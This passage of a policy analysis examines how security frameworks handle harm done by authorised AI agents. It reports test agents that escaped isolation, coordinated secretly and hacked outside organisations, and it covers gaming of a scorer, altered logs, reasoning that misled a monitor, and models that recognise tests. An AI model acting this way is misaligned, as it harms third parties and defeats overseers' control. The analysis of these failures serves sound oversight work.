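It gave three examples. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. An agent without access to email discovers it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system infers salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Nobody attacked these agents, and each used only the permissions it had.

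The definition of an incident in SP 800-61 comes from federal law and covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic wrote that an agent using access it was given arguably has that authority, and that the harm often lies in an action, such as sending a message, rather than in the state of data.

NIST had excluded such cases elsewhere too, according to Anthropic. Its guide to attacks on machine learning leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and its guide to misuse leaves out accidents. A draft profile for generative AI listed misaligned goals among the risks in April 2024, but NIST dropped the passage from the final version that July. Anthropic acknowledged that each decision was reasonable for its document, but together the decisions left the agent's own conduct unaddressed. With the April draft, NIST had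 publicly named the risk almost two years before it asked for comments on it.

Anthropic's argument is somewhat too strong because it omits half the definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) quotes the full definition, under which an event is also an incident if it violates the law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. A company whose policy forbids agents to send messages through calendar invitations could therefore treat the second example as an incident today, but it would have to anticipate this method before an agent used it. Email deletion is also a poor example of harm outside data security, since the user has lost data, though it illustrates the problem of authority well.

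At a workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*). For attacks, the proposal kept a definition based on lawful authority, confidentiality, integrity and availability. For misuse and malfunction, it dropped those criteria, and the only test was whether the development, use or failure of an AI system had caused harm. Its examples of malfunction include invented facts and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

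This changes the definition of harm, which NIST's overlays and January notice had left as it was. But the planned guidance on misuse and malfunction would concentrate on national security and public safety, so it might not cover a lost set of donor records. The guidance is also some way off. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed updating SP 800-61 as future work.

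The three agencies' guidance, released on 16 October, is the furthest that federal officials have gone. It is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*) and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the action counts as instructed and falls under ordinary cybersecurity. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment might cause only a control incident.

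### An agent that deletes too much

The charity's database shows how the older controls work on a case like Anthropic's. The charity gives an agent an account that can read, edit and delete donor records. An employee asks it to delete "the records from 2015 and the records from the Leeds office", meaning only the Leeds records from 2015. The database holds 20,000 records from 2015 and 9,000 from Leeds, including 1,500 that are in both groups. The agent deletes every record in either group, 27,500 in all, 26,000 of them by mistake.

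| Control | SP 800-53 code | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Check the account's permissions | AC-3 | None, because the agent may delete records |
| Limit permissions to what the task needs | AC-6 | Could reduce the damage, though the task does need deletion |
| Require a second person's approval | AC-3(2) | Could prevent it, if the approver sees the number of records |
| Watch for unusual activity | SI-4 | May raise an alarm, probably after the deletion |
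| Log what happens | AU-2 | Shows what the agent deleted, but not how it understood the request |
| Keep backups | CP-9 | Restores the records, apart from recent changes |
| Repair flaws | SI-2 | None, because there is no patch to install |
| Handle incidents | IR-4 | Applies once somebody decides that this is an incident |

The charity could have perfect passwords, encryption and virus scanning and still lose the same 26,000 records, because those controls exist to keep intruders out. The CVE catalogue does not help either, because there is no faulty program version to list. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for a similar catalogue of AI flaws. Users could learn from such a catalogue that a model tends to misread requests of this kind, but they would not find a dependable repair there.

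Controls that limit damage from any cause work much better. A nightly backup would restore nearly everything, whoever or whatever deleted it. The charity could also apply least privilege more cleverly, by letting the agent mark records for deletion, which the database would erase 30 days later. Both remedies work only if the action can be reversed. If the agent had misread a request to pay suppliers or write to donors, a backup would not bring back the money or the letters.

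Approval by a second person is the control that comes closest to preventing the mistake, but NIST's default control sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all omit it. Its value also depends on what the approver sees. An approver would probably question the figure of 27,500, but if shown the employee's sentence instead, would probably read it as the employee did and approve it.

Anthropic recommends something similar, in which the agent presents a plan before it acts and flags irreversible steps. It also trains Claude to ask when a request is unclear, and reports that on the most complex tasks Claude does so on 16.4 per cent of turns. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. People also can't check every action, because an agent may take hundreds in a session and users who have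 to approve each one soon click without reading.

The charity would still have to decide how to classify the event. Under SP 800-61, it is an incident if the agent lacked lawful authority or broke a policy, and both are debatable. It is fairly clearly a malfunction as Raunak and Cihon use the term, though it may be too small for the guidance they plan. Whether it is a control incident depends on how "uninstructed" is interpreted, because the employee did ask for deletions, and the request could be read the way the agent read it.

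The October guidance lists ten technical controls, and the agencies tie nine of them to existing NIST documents. The exception, which would have saved the charity's records, is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits.

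## How the frameworks handle harm done by an authorised AI agent

The charity's agent deleted 26,000 donor records because it misunderstood an honest request. An agent with valid credentials can also do damage because an outsider tricked it, its user means harm, or it pursues its task in ways nobody allowed. These cases can look identical in a security log, but they need different remedies.

### Four causes of one log entry

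Suppose the agent emails the donor list to an outside address. The log shows only that an authorised account sent a file, whichever of four causes was responsible. An attacker may have hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in a letter it was summarising. An employee who is about to leave may have misused it by asking for the list. The agent may have made a mistake, confusing the charity's printing firm with another firm of a similar name. Or it may be misaligned. The charity told it to improve the response to an appeal and never to share donor data, but it sent the list to an online analysis service anyway because that would improve its results.

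| Case | Existing controls that help most | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked by an attacker | Limits on where the agent can send data, fixed checks outside the model | Hidden instructions that cause harm within those limits |
| Misused by its user | The user's own permissions, logs that name the user | Users who are entitled to the data |
| Mistaken | Backups, approval, a clear statement of scope | Actions that nobody can reverse |
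| Misaligned | Isolation, least privilege, monitoring | An agent that looks for a way round them |

The frameworks handle hijacking best, but they can also deal with much misuse if the agent works with the permissions of whoever is instructing it. If a charity instead gives its agent a single account with broad access, an employee who is barred from the donor list can get the list by asking the agent for it.

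Misalignment is harder to handle because some controls depend on the agent's cooperation. A written rule against sharing data helps an agent that would otherwise guess wrongly, but it may not stop one that finds a reason to ignore the rule. Least privilege and isolation limit the damage whatever the cause, as long as the agent cannot break them.

Each of the four emails is a loss of confidentiality, so the frameworks cover the harm. They are weaker when the harm falls on someone outside the organisation. SP 800-53 aims to protect other organisations too, but in practice a risk assessment usually starts with a list of what an organisation owns. If the charity's agent broke into the printing firm's computers, the firm would have an ordinary security breach, but the charity's own data would still be private, accurate and available. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026.

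### How OpenAI classified the warnings

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's own customer data or products.

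The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software. In May, agents in training had started using it as a message board. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet through it. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

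| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | How they treated it | What they had not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | An evaluation that could continue | Agents had gained administrator rights the day before |
| 5 July | Artifactory down, with signs of an unauthorised administrator | A compromised server | The importance of the message board |
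| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | A possible risk to OpenAI's data | OpenAI's agents were the intruders |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in the research network | Unexpected behaviour in an evaluation | The link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Probably the same incident | |

On 27 June, responders correctly traced an automated alert to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert may have looked harmless because an agent whose task is hacking will probe a network.

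Artifactory failed late on 4 July, overloaded by the agents' activity. This time the responders found the administrator access and followed the steps a good incident plan would include. They took the server offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed the next day.

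That sequence works against an outside intruder, who has to find another way in. Here the intruder was part of the workload that OpenAI restarted. Replacing the server had erased the agents' messages, but OpenAI had trained one of the models while the earlier message board was in use. Agents running that model built a new board on 8 July, and others soon found it. The responders on 27 June had known about the first board, yet OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response were still unaware of its existence and significance in early July.

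Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials the agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

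On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly described "an unprecedented cyber incident". By the time of its technical report in late August, it was also calling the agents' behaviour misaligned. The earlier labels were accurate but incomplete, since there had been an evaluation, a compromised server and a cyberattack. Describing a model as misaligned raises the question of whether to run it again, as well as how to repair the server. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

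### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack from inside OpenAI over six days. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what its staff saw and decided comes from the company.

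Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret code. The agents worked out how to generate the codes without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the codes alone would have earned full marks.

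The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

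This was therefore misalignment more than error, although it partly resembled hijacking. Agents joined after reading messages from other agents, some of which contained assignments. OpenAI lists those messages among the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. A responder looking for evidence of hijacking would have found instructions from outside the task but no outside attacker.

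The day after OpenAI's announcement, Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had followed their assigned goal in an unexpected way and had shown no sign of scheming. He was right that they had not adopted a goal unrelated to the test. The later investigation did find deception, but the models mostly tried to deceive the imagined scorer and very rarely people.

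The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### How far an agent resembles a disloyal employee

Mallah warns of a "synthetic insider", comparing a misaligned agent to a disloyal employee. SP 800-53's measures against such employees include an insider-threat programme, background checks, penalties for breaking the rules and separation of duties, which means no one can complete a sensitive action alone.

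The analogy is weakest on motive. Investigators look for debts, grievances or loyalty to someone else, none of which would have identified the agents at OpenAI. They were trying to pass a test, as their operator wanted. A more useful warning sign was a task that could not be completed honestly. Operators can check for such tasks in advance, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they give it to a model.

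Deterrence also works less well on AI agents than on employees. An employee may fear dismissal or prison, but several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. Some hesitated, especially those with a lot of computing time left, and other agents pressed them to go ahead. The threat of shutdown is unlikely to deter an agent that believes it has already failed.

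The number of copies matters because separation of duties relies on people making independent decisions. If one employee in 100 would join a fraud, the chance that two independent employees would both join is one in 10,000. Copies of a model may not be independent. If the second copy goes along 90 per cent of the time once the first has agreed, the chance is nearly one in 100, about 90 times as high. A rate of 90 per cent is plausible, since more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew quickly joined. However, those agents were not a random sample, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never found the board.

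Agents also leave less time to react. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of nearly five a minute. The agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A manager who reviews unusual activity every Friday might catch an employee who copies a few files each week, but this attack would have started and ended between reviews.

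In other respects an agent is easier to supervise than an employee. Its operator can record everything it does, read much of its reasoning, replay a decision under different conditions and stop every copy at once. For example, OpenAI had halted all use and training of the research model by 25 July.

These advantages depend on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the recorded output of their commands, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. An operator would benefit from keeping a record that the agent cannot change.

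### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside company. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

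In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. In September it reported finding the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Few of the 481 million transcripts can have offered a route to a real target, so the total is little help in estimating how often a model would attack one if it could.

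| Model | What it did | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Misaligned |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Between mistaken and misaligned |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Between mistaken and misaligned |
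| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a stranger's machine after failing to abandon an impossible task | Mostly mistaken |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely believed them. By 31 August, it was blaming a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and named the two faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

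Anthropic had by then tested whether the model's stated beliefs explained its actions. It showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 run, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often.

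An agent that is merely mistaken should change course when somebody corrects the mistake. Mythos 5 mostly did so only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. A company that puts its rules at the start of a long task may therefore rely on them too much.

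Opus 4.7 was easier to correct. It correctly identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. After Anthropic added a notice that access was prohibited, the rate fell to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were read-only. A direct note from the operator stopped the interactions completely. Such warning notices are an old security measure, included in SP 800-53, and this one worked fairly well on an AI model.

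In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

Giving the model an acceptable way to stop was more reliable. Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay from the point where it lost its original target, the model did this within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, eight times, but its exit command did not work. SP 800-53 has no obvious counterpart to a working exit, probably because ordinary software does not look for another way when it cannot do a job.

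Anthropic also built a simulated version of the hacking exercise to compare its models. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The improvement is probably real, but the rates are hard to interpret because the test software was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models caused severe harm only after correctly identifying the environment as simulated.

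The same biased reasoning could mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself based on Claude, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. A security team that uses one model to watch another should probably have the monitor assess the actions separately from the other model's reasoning.

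Anthropic found no single cause, but it now considers one training decision a mistake that probably contributed to the behaviour. Mythos 5's training left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy. Somebody auditing the test network against an IT-security framework would have had no reason to look for this omission.

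### What better isolation would and would not solve

On a simpler reading of both companies' incidents, the models did what one might expect in a hacking test, and the failure was in containing them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but adds that no single control is fully reliable.

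Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same Artifactory credential, and Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of protection without checking that it worked. As at Davis-Besse, ordinary precautions would have prevented a good deal of trouble. Isolation should clearly come first in hacking tests, because it is easier to verify that a network is closed than that a model will behave well, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

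But isolation does not explain why models with the same opportunity behaved so differently. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12 per cent of runs, about a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Several independent barriers might have held them, but each barrier is also software that the agents can study.

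Many agents cannot be isolated because they need access to do their work. Anthropic acknowledges that, in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it. The charity's agent needs email to write to donors, so the charity depends partly on how the agent chooses to use it.

OpenAI argues that its commercial products are better protected than its research tests. In early experiments, a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task when it used the instructions and software from those products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, though they come from OpenAI's own tests after the event. Both measures guide or check a model's behaviour rather than isolate it, so the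 results also support the view that isolation is not enough.

OpenAI's repairs in early July show the limits of treating such an event only as a security problem. The company fixed the server but restarted the agents. It is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, covering attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. The procedure will also specify who can pause a system and who must approve restarting it. When an alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Responders had confirmed on 27 June that the agents' activity was real, so this rule would probably have required them to stop the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

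## How the frameworks handle abilities that nobody specified

OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A security team has a harder job when a model has an ability that nobody specified, because an IT-security assessment starts from what a system is meant to do.

Suppose the charity wants a model to summarise letters from donors. Its security team would apply least functionality, a control in SP 800-53 under which an organisation switches off whatever a system does not need for its purpose. This is simple on an ordinary server, because the manual lists the functions and an administrator can disable those that aren't needed, such as file sharing. A language model has no such list, and the same weights that let it summarise a letter may also let it find a security hole in the charity's donation page. The charity can withhold tools from the model, but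 it cannot switch off the ability, and it may not know that the ability exists.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. For example, scores on simple arithmetic were close to zero for versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and rose abruptly at that size.

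Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Researchers often used exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
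|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, can make gradual progress look sudden. On a task with many steps, a model's score barely changes when its accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but jumps after a smaller rise from 80 to 95 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which was exact match. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match could disguise gradual progress.

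Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues studied why scores on specific tests remained so hard to forecast. They found that multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one, which is hard to predict.

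A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an ability can catch people unprepared without appearing suddenly. Exact match is also often the right way to score a danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. The average rose by a little over a third. Both measures are accurate, but the network's owner would care more about the rise in completed attacks.

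A smooth trend gives warning only if somebody plots it in advance and it continues. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this measure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plotted it against release dates, so the acceleration doesn't disprove the usual relationship between prediction and computing power. But anyone who had extended the old trend through 2026 would have greatly underestimated the improvement.

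### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it generally, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the danger came from general improvements, not from specialised training in hacking.

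Most existing tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved all 35 challenges from a standard hacking benchmark on every one of ten tries. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model to partners, no public test of writing exploits (working attacks on known flaws) was hard enough to measure its ability. Harder tests appeared within weeks. On ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

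*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Somebody relying on that trend would have expected a model this capable in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

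The benchmarks mostly measure how well models write exploits, and the evidence on how well they find flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

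The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doubts that the model broke the trend after accounting for its size and the time that had passed. That may be right, but it doesn't help a security team much. Hacking was a known danger, and AISI had been testing models for it since 2023. But it was uncertain when a general-purpose model would become good enough at hacking to matter, and the available forecasts were off by months.

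### Measuring ability at the frontier

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon, now a common measure of general progress. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person five hours, though the model may finish it much faster.

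The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Time horizons are getting harder to measure precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a specialist at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide for her to tell whether the forecast was failing, because the set contained few long tasks and the model had solved most of the others. November's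 figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks.

Two statistical checks help show which parts of the measure are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

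The horizon also depends on what kind of work METR includes. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's.

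Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use a time horizon to forecast which jobs AI can do. It is less reassuring about hacking. An exploit either works or fails, so the result is usually easy to check, and a model that is mediocre at choosing research projects can still be dangerous to a computer network.

### When an old assessment should expire

IT security frameworks already have rules for changes to a system. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to analyse how a change could affect security before making it. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment when an organisation proposes or makes a significant change. SP 800-37, NIST's guide to authorising federal systems, gives examples of significant changes, including a new operating system, new hardware or a different way of processing information.

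These rules can easily be extended to cover replacing one model with another, provided that somebody says the model is different. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, twice as often as the first version. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Both checkpoints had the same name. Epoch AI identifies the stronger one as the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, so AISI's first published results apparently described a weaker model than the one already in use.

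New tools can change what a model can do even if the model itself stays the same. On ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard software. Cheng and colleagues note that one other model succeeded on two flaws when it ran inside proprietary software. Someone who tested it only with the standard software would have concluded that the model lacked this ability.

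Change-control rules are weakest when a model's abilities improve without anyone installing anything. A model can often do better if its operator lets it work for longer, which uses more computation. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, for each attempt at its simulated attacks. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected further gains from more tokens.

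| Change | Evidence that it matters | Would ordinary change control catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Completed attacks rose from three to six in ten | Yes, if the supplier gives it a new version number |
| New tools | One model went from no full exploits to two of 41 | Usually, if the organisation treats tools as software |
| More computation | Scores still rising at the largest budget tested | Probably not, because the software is the same |

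A sensible rule would tie each test result to the exact checkpoint, tools and computing budget that produced it, and require new evidence if an organisation went beyond any of these. Repeating every test after every minor update would waste a lot of effort, as it would with medical devices, so the rule also needs a way to separate large changes from small ones. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable", it has to publish how the model affects its latest risk report. This trigger is useful, but Anthropic decides when a model meets it, and giving an old model a bigger computing budget would not obviously count as a release.

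An assessment should probably expire after a fixed time as well, because outsiders may find better ways to use an unchanged model. The threat from other people's models also grows. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will lengthen about tenfold between annual reviews.

Evidence from older models needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists "Experience with prior models" among its evidence. A good record is useful evidence, but it may partly reflect that the older models were less able to do damage, much as Boeing's early assessment of MCAS depended on a limit that Boeing later raised. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, yet warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

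### Models that recognise a test

Retesting helps only if a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

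*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Such scores depend partly on which transcripts are chosen. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. The benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or acts on the answer.

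Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety lab, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic looked for less visible signs in its safety tests of Mythos Preview, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. It found awareness of being tested in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in what the model wrote, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. In a sample of real programming sessions, the rate was about 0.3 per cent. The overall rate in tests is fairly low, but Anthropic found much more awareness in certain scenarios, including those that threatened the model with shutdown or gave it a lot of freedom when the stakes were high. A regulator would most want reliable results in those scenarios.

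Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100 real situations. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 trials is about 5 per cent. Now suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well when it does. The chance of seeing no harm rises to 74 per cent, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the model is safe. Running more trials of the same kind would strengthen that evidence only slowly.

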